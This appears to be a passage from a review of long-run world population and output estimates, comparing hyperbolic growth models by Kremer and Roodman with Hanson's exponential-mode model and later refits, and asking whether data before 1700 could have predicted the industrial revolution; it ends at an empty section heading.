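Zahid and colleagues found in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016) that populations worldwide grew by about 0.04% a year, doubling roughly every 1,700 years, during most of the Holocene, the warm period that began about 12,000 years ago. Societies adopting farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period. Bettinger discusses the study's evidence from Wyoming and Colorado in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (2016). Foragers there between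 13,000 and 6,000 years ago sustained growth comparable to that of farmers.

This rate is very close to Kremer's average of 0.037% for 10,000 BC to the year 1, which makes that average more credible. But steady growth at this rate fits a hyperbolic curve badly. In Kremer's estimates, population grew about 42-fold over those ten thousand years. Growth should therefore have been about eight times as fast at the end as at the start with a scale exponent of 0.55, and 42 times as fast with an exponent of 1. Still, an average over thousands of years could conceal some acceleration.

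The regional records that Garfinkel looked at show less steady growth. It often came in a burst within a single millennium, which archaeologists usually attribute to the start of intensive farming in the region. In many places population then levelled off or fell, and in China it may have stagnated for thousands of years after farming arrived. Global growth could still have been smooth, because the regional bursts happened at different times and would partly average out.

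Genetic evidence seems to conflict with the finding that farming populations grew no faster than foraging ones. Gignoux, Henn and Mountain (2011), whom Newberry cites, concluded that farming made populations grow five times as fast as they had in earlier hunter-gatherer expansions. Both results could be right, because Zahid and colleagues compared farmers with foragers of the same period, and forager populations may also have grown faster once the climate warmed. But Newberry thinks genetic methods aren't yet good enough to answer large questions about world population.

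The amount of radiocarbon-datable material that people leave behind depends on how they live as well as on how many of them there are. A village that stays in one place for generations may leave more than the same number of people moving between camps. In the discussion under Garfinkel's review, Christiano says he doesn't trust radiocarbon counts to track changes in growth while people are changing how they live and what they make. This is a serious difficulty because the arrival of farming changed both. Christiano also suspects that researchers choose the date when "intensive agriculture" began by looking for when growth took off, in which case farming hardly explains the burst. Garfinkel replies that he doesn't know whether they do. He puts the chance at about one in three that radiocarbon data are useless for telling gradual acceleration from a sudden change.

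Christiano thinks the Chinese population series is the only dataset in the review that should count as evidence on its own. He finds it compatible with continuous acceleration once he averages over longer periods and allows for reasonable noise. Garfinkel thinks everything except the radiocarbon data probably provides almost no evidence on this question. He recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

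### Running the growth rate backwards

Christiano has a simple argument that growth must have sped up at some point after 10,000 BC. Suppose that the world economy grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown during that time by a factor of

$$5^{10{,}000/1{,}700} \approx 13{,}000$$

Projecting population back from Kremer's 610 million in 1700 at the same constant growth rate gives 122 million people in the year 1 and only about 9,400 in 10,000 BC. That is far too few, because people already lived in the Americas and Australia as well as the Old World by then. Growth before the year 1 must therefore have been slower than growth after it.

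But the conclusion depends heavily on the fivefold figure. Christiano says that if the economy only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is far more plausible. The table applies both of his cases to population and adds two that use Kremer's own figures.

| Growth after the year 1 | Population in the year 1 | Growth over the previous 10,000 years at the same rate | Implied population in 10,000 BC |
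|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold by 1700 | 122 million | 13,000-fold | 9,400 |
| 3.6-fold by 1700 (Kremer) | 170 million | 1,800-fold | 93,000 |
| 2.5-fold by 1500 (Kremer) | 170 million | 450-fold | 380,000 |
| Twofold by 1500 | 212 million | 100-fold | 2.1 million |

Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, so his figures imply that growth sped up, though by less than in Christiano's first example. Most of the evidence for a speed-up disappears in the twofold case, which requires only 25% more people in the year 1 than Kremer estimates. Christiano accepts that the real error for that year could easily be a factor of two or more. For now, he agrees with Garfinkel that the data don't show whether growth was accelerating much just before the industrial revolution.

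According to Roodman, HYDE's makers put the possible error in their population estimates at ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC. They don't say how likely the true figure is to fall inside each range, and the range for 10,000 BC can't be taken literally, since its lower end is zero. The next table keeps Kremer's totals for 10,000 BC and 1500 and varies only the population in the year 1, within HYDE's range.

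| Population in the year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to 1 | Yearly growth, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 million (75% lower) | 0.024% | 0.154% |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million (36% higher) | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 265 million (same as in 1000) | 0.042% | 0.031% |
| 298 million (75% higher) | 0.043% | 0.024% |

Average growth after the year 1 could have been anywhere from little more than half to more than six times as fast as before it. If the population in that year was 231 million, the two rates would have been the same. Maddison uses higher figures for Asia in that year than the atlas does, so Kremer's total could plausibly be too low.

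Someone forecasting in 1700 would have cared most about the previous two centuries. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.18% a year between 1500 and 1700, about three times as fast as in the fifteen centuries before. If his total for 1500 is right but the one for 1700 is off by up to 25%, the true rate was between 0.04% and 0.29%. These are extreme cases, because an error that raised both totals by the same percentage would not change the growth rate. Garfinkel is fairly confident that there was far more growth between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but he thinks the exact shape of the curve is very uncertain. His regression on data up to 1700 does not settle whether growth was accelerating.

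The Americas add to the uncertainty. Guinnane reports that early-twentieth-century estimates of the population north of Mexico City before European contact ranged from 1.2 million to 18 million. Later research narrowed the range to between 1.2 and 6.1 million, still a fivefold difference. A higher estimate for 1500 means that more people must have died after contact, and that population elsewhere must have grown faster to reach any given world total in 1700.

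Errors of this size could not account for the acceleration after 1700. On Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.49% a year between 1700 and 1900, and changing the 1700 total by up to 25% either way gives a rate between 0.38% and 0.63%. Average growth before 1700 must have been far lower. Even if only 400,000 people were alive in 10,000 BC, a tenth of Kremer's figure, population would have grown by an average of just 0.06% a year from then until 1700.

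Output and population before 1700 are much harder to trace, partly because a growth rate measured over thousands of years averages good and bad times. A population that grew quickly for centuries and then lost most of its gains to famine or plague could have the same average growth rate as one that grew slowly throughout. If disasters became rarer, the average would rise even if people invented things no faster than before. Accurate totals for 10,000 BC, the year 1 and 1500 would show whether average growth had risen, but not whether it rose gradually or jumped as each region took up farming.

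## What does a growth model fitted only to data before 1700 forecast?

Suppose the population and income figures for early history are right. A forecaster in 1700 who had them would have seen 24 estimates of GWP, rising from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $397 billion in 1700 (all in 1990 dollars). By 1820, output had reached $741 billion. When Roodman fitted his stochastic growth model to those 24 estimates alone, it predicted less growth by 1820 than actually occurred, although it gave some chance to growth that large.

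### A growth equation with shocks

Roodman starts from the hyperbolic equation, in which the growth rate is s times output to the power B, and adds a constant and a random term:

$$\frac{dY}{Y} = \left(sY^{B} + \delta\right)dt + \sigma\,Y^{B/2}\,dW$$

Y is GWP in billions of dollars, and the left-hand side is its proportional growth over a short interval dt. The constant δ covers gains or losses that happen whatever the size of the economy, such as buildings wearing out or people forgetting skills. The last term is the shock, where dW is a new random number at every instant, with an average of zero, and σ sets how strongly it affects growth. The model has four parameters (s, B, δ and σ) with which to explain twelve thousand years of history.

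A shock changes the size of the economy, and size affects all later growth. The economy with a B of 1 that starts at size 1 and grows at 1% a year at first reaches infinity after 100 years. Without a shock, it reaches size 5 after 80 years. If an invention adds 10% to it at the start, it reaches 9.2 instead. If a plague removes 10% at the start, it reaches 3.2. The invention therefore adds 83% and the plague subtracts only 36%, although the two shocks were equally large. Under exponential growth, each would still make a difference of 10% after 80 years.

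Early good luck speeds up all later growth, while bad luck slows the economy but also slows the rate at which it falls further behind. The model's forecasts therefore have a fat upper tail, so very large outcomes are much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

The randomness in a one-variable model also represents details that the model leaves out. Roodman simulated an economy with no random shocks, in which technology, capital, population and skills each grow out of total output. He started population at 1 and the other three inputs at 0.03117, and after a long period of near-stagnation the economy exploded around 1800. When he started those three at 0.03107 instead, it never took off. Nobody could measure the starting conditions of such a system precisely enough to forecast the date, even without random shocks.

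Roodman made the size of the random term depend on B so that he could solve the equation exactly. He did not estimate that relationship from the historical record. With his preferred estimates, growth typically varies from year to year by about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE and by about 2.4 points in 1700. He warns that the restriction may lead the model to misjudge how random history was. Such an error would affect the back-test, because a forecast's percentiles depend directly on how much randomness the model assumes.

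He chooses the four numbers by maximum likelihood. For any candidate set, the equation gives a probability distribution for each GWP figure based on the one before. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual figures gives the probability of the whole series, and the best fit is the set that makes this highest. The method works well with unevenly spaced data, which is useful here because the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

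Roodman tested maximum likelihood estimation on artificial histories that he generated with B set to 0.552. It recovered that value with almost no bias and a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the kind of regression Kremer used. This is a fair test of the statistics, but it assumes that history follows the model's equation.

### The fit to the whole record

Roodman wrote the paper in 2020, using data that end in 2019, but did not post it to a preprint server until May 2026. He fitted the model to four versions of the series, which start either a million years ago or in 10,000 BCE and include either every yearly figure after 1950 or roughly one per decade.

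| Start of data | Figures after 1950 | B | Median year of infinite output, starting from 2019 | Chance of never exploding, starting from the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | yearly | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | yearly | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 | almost zero |

He mildly prefers the last version because it starts after language evolved, which probably changed how ideas spread, and because it uses figures ten years apart. Yearly data can make the estimate of B too low, since output tends to return to its trend after booms and recessions but the equation treats these swings as permanent. The preferred estimate of B has a standard error of 0.05, and the median date of 2047 has a standard error of eight years.

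The first row is odd because 98% of histories never take off in the model fitted to a million years of data, which would mean humanity was extremely lucky. Roodman offers two explanations. The model may be roughly right, and we should not be surprised by our luck because only people in a lucky history are around to study growth. Or the model may leave out too much, which he says it surely does. Either way, where the data begin greatly affects how likely an industrial revolution looks from the start.

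Errors in the ancient figures seem to matter less. Roodman scaled GWP down in proportion to HYDE's margins of error, which cut the figures by 63% for 10,000 BCE, 53% for the year 1 and 22% for 1700. B fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050. Scaling the figures up by the same factors gave a B of 0.62 and a date of 2043. With both series ending in 2000, switching to DeLong's output series lowered B from 0.60 to 0.52 and moved the date from 2031 to 2022.

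These results are reassuring about the full fit, but they are little evidence about a fit that stops in 1700. Both scaling tests move every early figure in the same direction, so they don't test what happens if one figure is too high and its neighbour too low. They also keep the figures from 1820 to 2019, a period in which output grew about a hundredfold and for which the estimates are far better. Those later figures keep B stable even when the ancient ones change.

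The full fit also overestimates recent growth. Its estimates imply expected growth of about 4% a year at the output of 1990 and about 7% at the output of 2019. Actual growth in Roodman's series averaged 3.1% in the 1990s and 3.6% between 2010 and 2019. The forecast of infinite output in 2047 therefore starts from a growth rate about twice the actual rate.

Starting from 10,000 BCE, the same fitted model gives a median explosion date of 1527, with a standard error of 3,263 years. This forecast relies on hindsight, because the model's parameters were chosen using data from the following twelve thousand years.

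### Stopping the data at 1700

In Roodman's back-test, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated histories. Each history used slightly different parameters because 24 figures are too few to estimate them precisely.

By itself, this is only moderately strong evidence that the model failed. If the model were correct, an outcome at least this extreme in either direction would occur about one time in ten. By contrast, the actual figure for 1820 is unremarkable under the model fitted to the full data, which includes the industrial revolution. Starting from $397 billion in 1700, that version gives a median of roughly $650 billion for 1820 and puts the actual figure at about the 65th percentile. These results are calculated from the published estimates and ignore their uncertainty.

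The growth rates behind the test are simple to work out from the output, population and income series that Roodman compiled.

| Period | GWP growth per year | Population growth per year | Growth in income per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 0.25% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| 1600–1700 | 0.13% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.46% | 0.07% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.41% | 0.43% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% | 0.79% | 1.30% |

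Growth halved in the seventeenth century to 0.13% a year, no faster than the average for the thousand years before the year 1. Someone in 1700 who looked only at the previous two hundred years would have seen a slowdown, but growth then quadrupled.

But most of the extra growth between 1700 and 1820 came from rising population and had little to do with factories. World population rose by 73%, from 603 million to 1.04 billion, while income per person rose by only 8%, so population accounts for almost nine-tenths of the growth in output. Roodman describes the industrial revolution as having "built a head of steam" by 1820, which is true of Britain, but world output had grown mainly because there were more people. Rising income per person accounted for about half of the growth in output between 1820 and 1870, and more than half between 1870 and 1913.

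An error in the 1700 figure could also account for part of the result. HYDE's margin of error for that year is 25%. If output in 1700 was $496 billion instead of $397 billion, growth over the next 120 years drops from 0.52% to 0.34% a year, and growth in the seventeenth century becomes much faster.

The later back-tests are harder to explain away. Roodman refitted the model for each of 14 dates between 1600 and 2019, using all earlier data, and started each forecast from the latest actual figure. The data for the 1870 forecast therefore included the fast growth of 1700 to 1820, and the data for the 1913 forecast also included the growth of 1820 to 1870. Actual output was still above the 90th percentile of the forecast both times. If the model were right, the chance of three such results in a row would be 1 in 1,000 for any particular three dates, and about 1 in 90 for a run of three somewhere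 among the 14.

The errors then changed direction. Actual output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 was low in the model's projected range, because growth had not accelerated as a hyperbola requires. In his technical paper, Roodman dates the run of low results from 1960. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that the model can't fully accommodate anything as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. He counts it as a virtue that the model's failures can be measured, which is fair, because most claims about the long-run growth curve offer no way to find out if they are wrong.

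### Garfinkel's regression on the early figures

Garfinkel asked the narrower question of whether the early population figures show any sign of hyperbolic growth. Using Kremer's data from 10,000 BC onwards, he fitted the growth rate to a constant times population raised to the power B, then re-estimated B as he added later figures. With data up to 1700, B lay between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, so the data do not rule out exponential growth. B became significantly greater than zero only when he included figures from about 1750 onwards.

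The intervals in Kremer's table differ greatly in length, so it is reasonable to give the longer ones more weight. When Garfinkel did this, B was significantly above zero for most of the period. But this result depended heavily on the growth rate for 10,000 to 5000 BC. That interval covers 5,000 of the 11,700 years before 1700, so it gets about 43% of the weight. Population grew from 4 million to 5 million during it, or by about 0.004% a year. Over the next thousand years it grew more than seven times as fast, from 5 million to 7 million, or by about 0.03% a year. Without the first interval, B was again indistinguishable from zero until around the industrial revolution.

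The figures for both dates are among the least reliable in the table. Even if they are accurate, the jump between them roughly coincides with the start of farming, and a single jump is weak evidence that growth rises smoothly with size. Garfinkel also compared an exponential curve with a hyperbola whose B is exactly 1. The exponential curve fitted the data better from 5000 BC until a couple of centuries before the industrial revolution. When he included the figure for 10,000 BC, both fitted about equally badly.

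Roodman objected that much of Garfinkel's essay tests whether B is 1, when it matters more whether B is above zero. Rejecting 1 would count against Kremer's version of the theory, but a B of 0.3 still leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. He said that if the data were perfectly accurate, he would have called the early record consistent with hyperbolic growth as long as B, estimated from 5000 BC to 1700, was not significantly below 0.5. On the actual data, the upper end of his range is about 0.5, so the regression is inconclusive. The regression also treats errors in the ordinary way, which was the less precise method in Roodman's test on artificial histories. Garfinkel allowed that a better treatment of errors might change the answer, but he thinks the data are too poor for such a fragile result to be strong evidence.

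Garfinkel's other argument is about fits to the whole record. If an economy did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew at a steady 2% a year, its growth rate would be zero while it was small and 2% once it was larger. A regression on the full history would therefore give a B significantly above zero, even though size never affected growth. Someone who trusted the regression would forecast a singularity, but the economy would keep growing at 2%.

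This weakens one of the more impressive results in the technical paper. Roodman compared his preferred fit with an exponential version of the model, which the data overwhelmingly rejected. Data from Garfinkel's imaginary economy would also have rejected it. A model with one constant growth rate fits badly whenever the growth rate has permanently increased, whatever the reason. The useful comparison is with a model in which the growth rate jumps once or twice.

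Roodman replied that Garfinkel had ignored the errors. Standard regressions assume that errors are independent, so knowing that one figure is above the curve doesn't help predict whether the next will be. A curve of the wrong shape usually breaks this assumption. In the imaginary economy, the fitted hyperbola would be too low just after 1700, when growth had already jumped to 2%, and too high later, when the curve kept rising and growth did not, so a run of positive errors would be followed by a run of negative ones. Kremer did check whether his errors were independent, so Roodman thought it unfair to say that Kremer's regressions showed only that growth had increased. Garfinkel answered that he had meant the main regressions, not those checks.

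The reply is right about method, but the same check counts against Roodman's model. In the preferred fit, the percentiles climb steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall at every step from 1960 onwards. Roodman tested the errors for independence and found that they were not independent (p = 0.007). A smooth curve leaves this pattern when it is fitted across a sudden change. History still need not have looked like Garfinkel's example, since growth kept rising after 1820 and reached about 5% a year in the 1960s. But Roodman accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes, and his model's errors are some of the best evidence that it did.

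### Direction, date and size

A rough calculation gives a sense of what someone could have forecast from the pre-1700 figures. A hyperbola without shocks has three free parameters, so it can pass exactly through three points. The table uses output in 10,000 BCE and 1700 from Roodman's series, plus one figure in between.

| Middle point | B | GWP in 1820 (billions) | GWP in 1913 (billions) | Doubling time falls below 100 years | Infinite output |
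|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.31 | $462 | $523 | about 3850 | about 4320 |
| Year 1000 | 0.48 | $534 | $694 | about 2310 | about 2610 |
| Year 1500 | 0.44 | $513 | $640 | about 2500 | about 2820 |
| What happened | | $741 | $2,767 | around 1820 | |

These curves are much cruder than Roodman's fit, which uses all 24 figures and allows for random variation, but they show what a hyperbolic curve forecasts when it is fitted without nineteenth-century data.

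All three get the direction right, since B is above zero and growth did speed up after 1700. But they do so mainly because the estimate for the distant past is low compared with later ones, and in Garfinkel's regression the acceleration was too weak to distinguish from zero. The most recent data in 1700 also showed growth slowing, so someone who gave more weight to the previous two centuries than to the Stone Age could reasonably have expected no acceleration.

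The curves put the industrial revolution about 500 years late at best and 2,000 years late at worst, taking a doubling time below 100 years as the threshold. The data fix the date even less precisely than this range suggests, because HYDE's margin of error for population in the year 1 is 75% either way. Changing output in that year by up to 75%, while keeping the other two points fixed, gives a B of anywhere between 0.12 and 0.73. With the highest output figure, the curve reaches infinity after the year 14,000. With the lowest, it does so in about 1913. A forecaster could have got the date roughly right by choosing a suitable output figure for the Roman era, but would have had no basis in the data for choosing it.

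The curves also underestimate the size of the change, since actual output by 1913 was four to five times what they give. They also don't show what the growth would consist of. When Roodman fitted his model to world income per person separately, the median simulated history took off before 6600 BCE. The equation cannot represent thousands of years of flat incomes followed by a rapid rise, because modeling the Malthusian link between income and population requires at least two variables.

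For 1820, the hyperbola forecasts barely better than an assumption of constant growth. Continuing the seventeenth century's growth rate gives output of $462 billion, and continuing the sixteenth century's gives $533 billion. The three hyperbolas cover nearly the same range. They differ from constant growth only over several centuries, so an observer in 1700 would have had to wait a long time to learn which pattern growth was following.

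Roodman's model adds an upper tail. Someone who believed it in 1700 would have seen about a 5% chance of output reaching at least $741 billion by 1820. That would have given them more reason to take the possibility seriously than most people at the time would have had, but they should still have expected output to be lower.

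## Was it one accelerating curve or a switch between growth modes?

On a graph with logarithmic scales for both output and the years left until 2050, Roodman's GWP series runs close to a straight line, which represents hyperbolic growth. The farming and industrial revolutions look like gentle bumps along it. But the errors in his back-tests follow a pattern, which suggests that the bumps matter, and some economists think they are the most important feature of the series. These economists think the growth rate was fairly steady for very long periods and changed only two or three times, when people took up a new way of making a living. If they are right, someone living near the end of one period might have seen no sign of the next in the output figures.

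### Hanson's exponential modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled two million years of world output as several exponential curves added together:

$$Y(t) = c_1\,2^{t/D_1} + c_2\,2^{t/D_2} + c_3\,2^{t/D_3} + c_4\,2^{t/D_4}$$

Each term has a starting size, c, and a fixed doubling time, D. A term with a short doubling time can start tiny and still eventually outgrow the others. The total grows at a steady rate for long periods and speeds up when a new term becomes the largest. Unlike the hyperbolic equation, this one has no link between the size of the economy and its growth rate.

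Hanson revised the paper several times in 2000, and the figures here come from the May revision. He used DeLong's output series but replaced the population estimates for before 10,000 BC.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, preferred model | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
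| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The 58-year term doesn't match any familiar way of life. Hanson thinks it is there only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from farming to industry, so the fit needs an extra step in between. His preferred model drops that term and combines the other modes with what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For an old mode x and a new mode y, it is

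$$Y = \left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

The power a controls how sharp the transition is. If a is 1, this is the plain sum. If a is very large, output equals whichever mode is bigger, so growth jumps to the new rate overnight. If a is close to 0, the transition takes a very long time. The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weight on the new mode is

$$w = \frac{y^{a}}{x^{a} + y^{a}}$$

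Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. With those values, w takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90% for farming, or fewer than three farming doublings. For industry it takes about 430 years, or 68 industrial doublings, compared with 40 years in a plain sum. He attributes the difference to farming having competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factory technology improved farming.

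Both of Hanson's models fit his 54 data points well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But his models should fit better, because each has eight free parameters and a hyperbola has three.

Roodman objects that the model, taken literally, has the beginnings of every economic revolution already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, growing too slowly to notice. For example, if the industrial term doubled every 15 years and made up about half of world output in 1903, it was smaller than one person's subsistence until the fifteenth century. Hanson suggests that a new mode may only become possible once the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy gets more chances to discover one. This looser reading avoids the problem because there is no industrial term until someone finds the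 new mode.

### What the modes would have shown in 1700

On either reading, a forecaster in 1700 could not have estimated the industrial term from output. In the plain sum, it made up about one part in 2,500 of world output that year, far less than the margin of error of about 25% on the total. The 58-year term was larger, at about 7% of output in 1500 and 42% in 1700, but those shares come from a fit that includes the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They imply growth of about 0.5% a year in 1700, whereas output in Roodman's series grew by only 0.13% a year over the seventeenth century, which would have given a forecaster no reason to add a 58-year term.

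Hanson's preferred model has a much more gradual transition, which ought to give more warning. Its fitted growth rate rises from 0.08% a year in 1000 to 0.13% in 1500, 0.22% in 1600 and 0.47% in 1700. Even if growth had followed that path, a forecaster early on could have noticed that it was rising but not how fast it would eventually be. Suppose the new mode doubled every 12.5 years instead of every 6.3, became dominant around 1952 instead of 2020, and had twice the power a. Growth in 1700 would differ by less than 0.02 percentage points, but by 2000 it would be about 3.5% a year instead of 5%.

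Hanson forecasts the next transition from earlier ones, assuming that the new growth mode will resemble past modes in how much faster it is than the one before and how much the economy grows before the new mode takes over. A forecaster using this method in 1700 would have had little data. The only earlier economic transition was from hunting to farming, though Hanson also counts the evolution of larger animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as a still earlier mode.

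On Hanson's preferred estimates, the hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast as brain size had, and farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of these ratios gives a doubling time of 4 to 6 years for the next mode, close to Hanson's estimate of 6.3 years for industry. But a 6.3-year doubling time implies growth of 11.6% a year, which world output has never sustained, so the prediction matches another estimate from the same model rather than observed growth. In Roodman's series, world output in the 2010s was growing fast enough to double about every 20 years.

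The method does much worse on timing. Hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings of output, and if farming had lasted for as many, industry would have become dominant around the year 3200. If farming had lasted for 16 doublings, as the brain-size mode did, the date would have been around 9700. The same statistics can give a probability instead of a date. If a mode lasts nine doublings on average and a doubling takes 909 years, the chance of a transition is a little over 1% per century. That estimate would have been about the same in 1700 as it had been for thousands of years.

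### Hanson's forecasts from 1900 and 2000

Hanson did run a back-test, but from 1900, using only data up to that year. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold in his series, which includes DeLong's allowance for new and better products. This is a good result because 35-fold growth requires an average of about 3.6% a year, well above the late nineteenth-century rate. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth. It estimated the new doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but put the transition around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that the model's timing is less reliable than its growth rates.

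By 1900, the record already included railways, steamships and a century of rising growth. A good forecast from that date is therefore evidence that the model can extrapolate a transition already under way, but not that it could have predicted the transition in 1700.

Growth since Hanson wrote provides a further test. His preferred model implies growth of about 5.4% a year in the 2010s, and the plain sum implies 4.7%. Actual growth was 3.6%, or about 4.3% if we add DeLong's allowance for new products. The plain sum was fairly close, and Hanson's preferred model was again less accurate.

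Hanson's preferred model gives the next mode a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of his December 2000 revision, he describes it as days, not years, and says the evidence suggests this only weakly. The narrow range comes from only three past ratios, all between about 140 and 250. The plain sum gives a range from under three weeks to four years. Estimates of when the next mode arrives also vary. If industry lasts as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1996 or 1976. Counting the doublings of each term separately moves those dates to 2067 and 2075, or 2120 if the brain-size mode is the guide.

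Hanson also calculated how such a transition would appear in output figures if it were as gradual, relative to the growth rates involved, as the industrial one. In his example, the new mode raises the world growth rate by less than 0.4% of its existing value in 2040 and by 6% of it in 2041, so anyone watching total output would have about a year's notice. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

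Roodman points out that Hanson's approach also implies a singularity if the sequence of growth modes continues. If every mode lasts eight doublings and is 150 times as fast as the one before, the industrial mode lasts about 50 years, the next four months and the one after that less than a day. Infinitely many modes then fit into 51 years. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the sequence long before that, and anyone who takes the hyperbola seriously must expect limits to stop hyperbolic growth too. The two models give similar long-run forecasts but differ in how much warning they imply before the next acceleration.

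### Farming as a second case

Farming began on a tiny scale. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* notes that when the people of Abu Hureyra, an early farming village in what is now Syria, were growing cereals, almost everyone else was still gathering and hunting. Hanson thinks that farming populations then grew exponentially for several thousand years before they were large enough to change the world total. In his plain sum, little of this growth would have shown up in the total.

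| Date | Farming's share of output | Yearly growth of farming | Yearly growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9000 BC | 3% | 0.081% | 0.003% |
| 7300 BC | 11% | 0.081% | 0.009% |
| 5600 BC | 33% | 0.081% | 0.027% |
| 4700 BC | 50% | 0.081% | 0.040% |

Between 9000 and 5600 BC, total output grows by less than half. Modern estimates for those years could be wrong by a factor of two, so nobody could detect the change in them. If there were 5 million foragers in 9000 BC, there were perhaps 160,000 farmers. Someone who had counted only the farmers could have measured the new growth rate more than four thousand years before farming became the larger part of the economy.

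The estimates of total world output do show an abrupt change. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasting questions about AI, checked whether output had ever doubled more than four times as fast as in any earlier doubling. It found that output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, after every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. A smooth acceleration with a small scale exponent would have included a doubling of intermediate length. But the population figures for this period are so speculative that the jump may not be real.

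The table also assumes that farming populations grew faster than foraging ones, but the radiocarbon and genetic evidence seem to conflict on this. If the radiocarbon study is right that they grew no faster, and growth sped up only when each region adopted intensive farming, early farming populations would not have provided the long warning that Hanson's model implies.

Even clear evidence that farmers were growing faster than everyone else would have been hard to recognise as the start of a new growth mode. Hanson notes that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, and nearly always slow down as the size of the economy limits them. An observer in 9000 BC would have needed some reason to think that cereal farmers would be an exception.

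### Two refits of the population record

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fits separate curves to successive periods of population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds nearly exponential growth until about 3000 BCE, with population doubling about every 1,900 years. (The abstract gives a shorter growth time, which doesn't match the fit in the body.) Growth then speeds up gradually until about 1700, when population switches to a much faster hyperbola.

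To describe growth before 1700, he adds a term for population size to the equation for exponential growth:

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{N}{N_B}\right)$$

N is population, T is 2,800 years and N_B is 390 million people. When population is far below N_B, the growth rate is nearly constant. When it is far above N_B, the rate rises in proportion to population, as in a hyperbola with a B of 1. A forecaster who used this equation would have expected growth to accelerate, but far more slowly than it did. The curve gives a population of about 710 million in 1900, when the true figure was 1.6 billion, and about 800 million today. On this curve, the first century in which population doubles starts around 2930, and population reaches infinity in 3130.

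Yakovenko dates the switch to 1693, where his two curves cross, and calculates that population growth roughly quadrupled then. The size of the jump depends on the baseline, since on Kremer's figures growth in the eighteenth century was 3.5 times as fast as in the seventeenth but only 1.6 times as fast as in the sixteenth. Yakovenko's early data come from HYDE, whose makers seem to have interpolated much of it, so the smoothness of the early curve is weak evidence. He attributes the switch to industry and fossil fuels, partly because population and atmospheric carbon dioxide rose together from 1700 to 2000. But coal hardly mattered to world growth until the nineteenth century, as Garfinkel remarks in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, so it can't explain a change in 1693.

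In the last piece of his fit, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. That peak is almost certainly too low. The UN-based estimate for July 2026 is already 8.30 billion and still rising, although the World Bank figures he uses are slightly lower than the UN's.

Ron Nielsen claims almost the opposite about 1700. He argues that population growth consists of separate hyperbolic segments, with no take-off at the industrial revolution. We can check this with Kremer's figures. In a hyperbola with a B of 1, the growth rate divided by population stays the same, so the right-hand column below should be constant.

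| Period | Yearly growth per billion people |
|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.21% |
| 1000–1200 | 0.50% |
| 1200–1400 | −0.04% |
| 1400–1600 | 0.51% |
| 1600–1700 | 0.20% |
| 1700–1800 | 0.53% |
| 1800–1900 | 0.50% |
| 1900–1960 | 0.47% |

Nielsen's claim fits these figures surprisingly well. The annual growth rate per billion people is close to 0.5% in every period after 1000 except the seventeenth century and the two centuries of the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. The jump around 1700 therefore looks like a return to the earlier pace. Someone in 1700 who treated the bad centuries as interruptions and projected growth at 0.5% a year per billion people would have forecast a population of 1.57 billion in 1900, within 4% of Kremer's figure, and an infinite population in about 2028.

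This is probably the best case that the record contained a warning, but it depends on a choice of which years to use, and that choice is much easier to make with hindsight. Someone who instead used the average for all the years from 1 to 1700, disasters included, would have forecast 880 million people in 1900 and an infinite population around 2360. Nobody in 1700 could know that a setback as large as the fourteenth century's would not happen again. The medieval figures are also rough.

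Income per person took off in the nineteenth century, whatever happened to population. A hyperbola fitted to population cannot rule out an industrial take-off in output, because most of the change after 1870 was in income.

### Priors, parameters and a test that nobody has run

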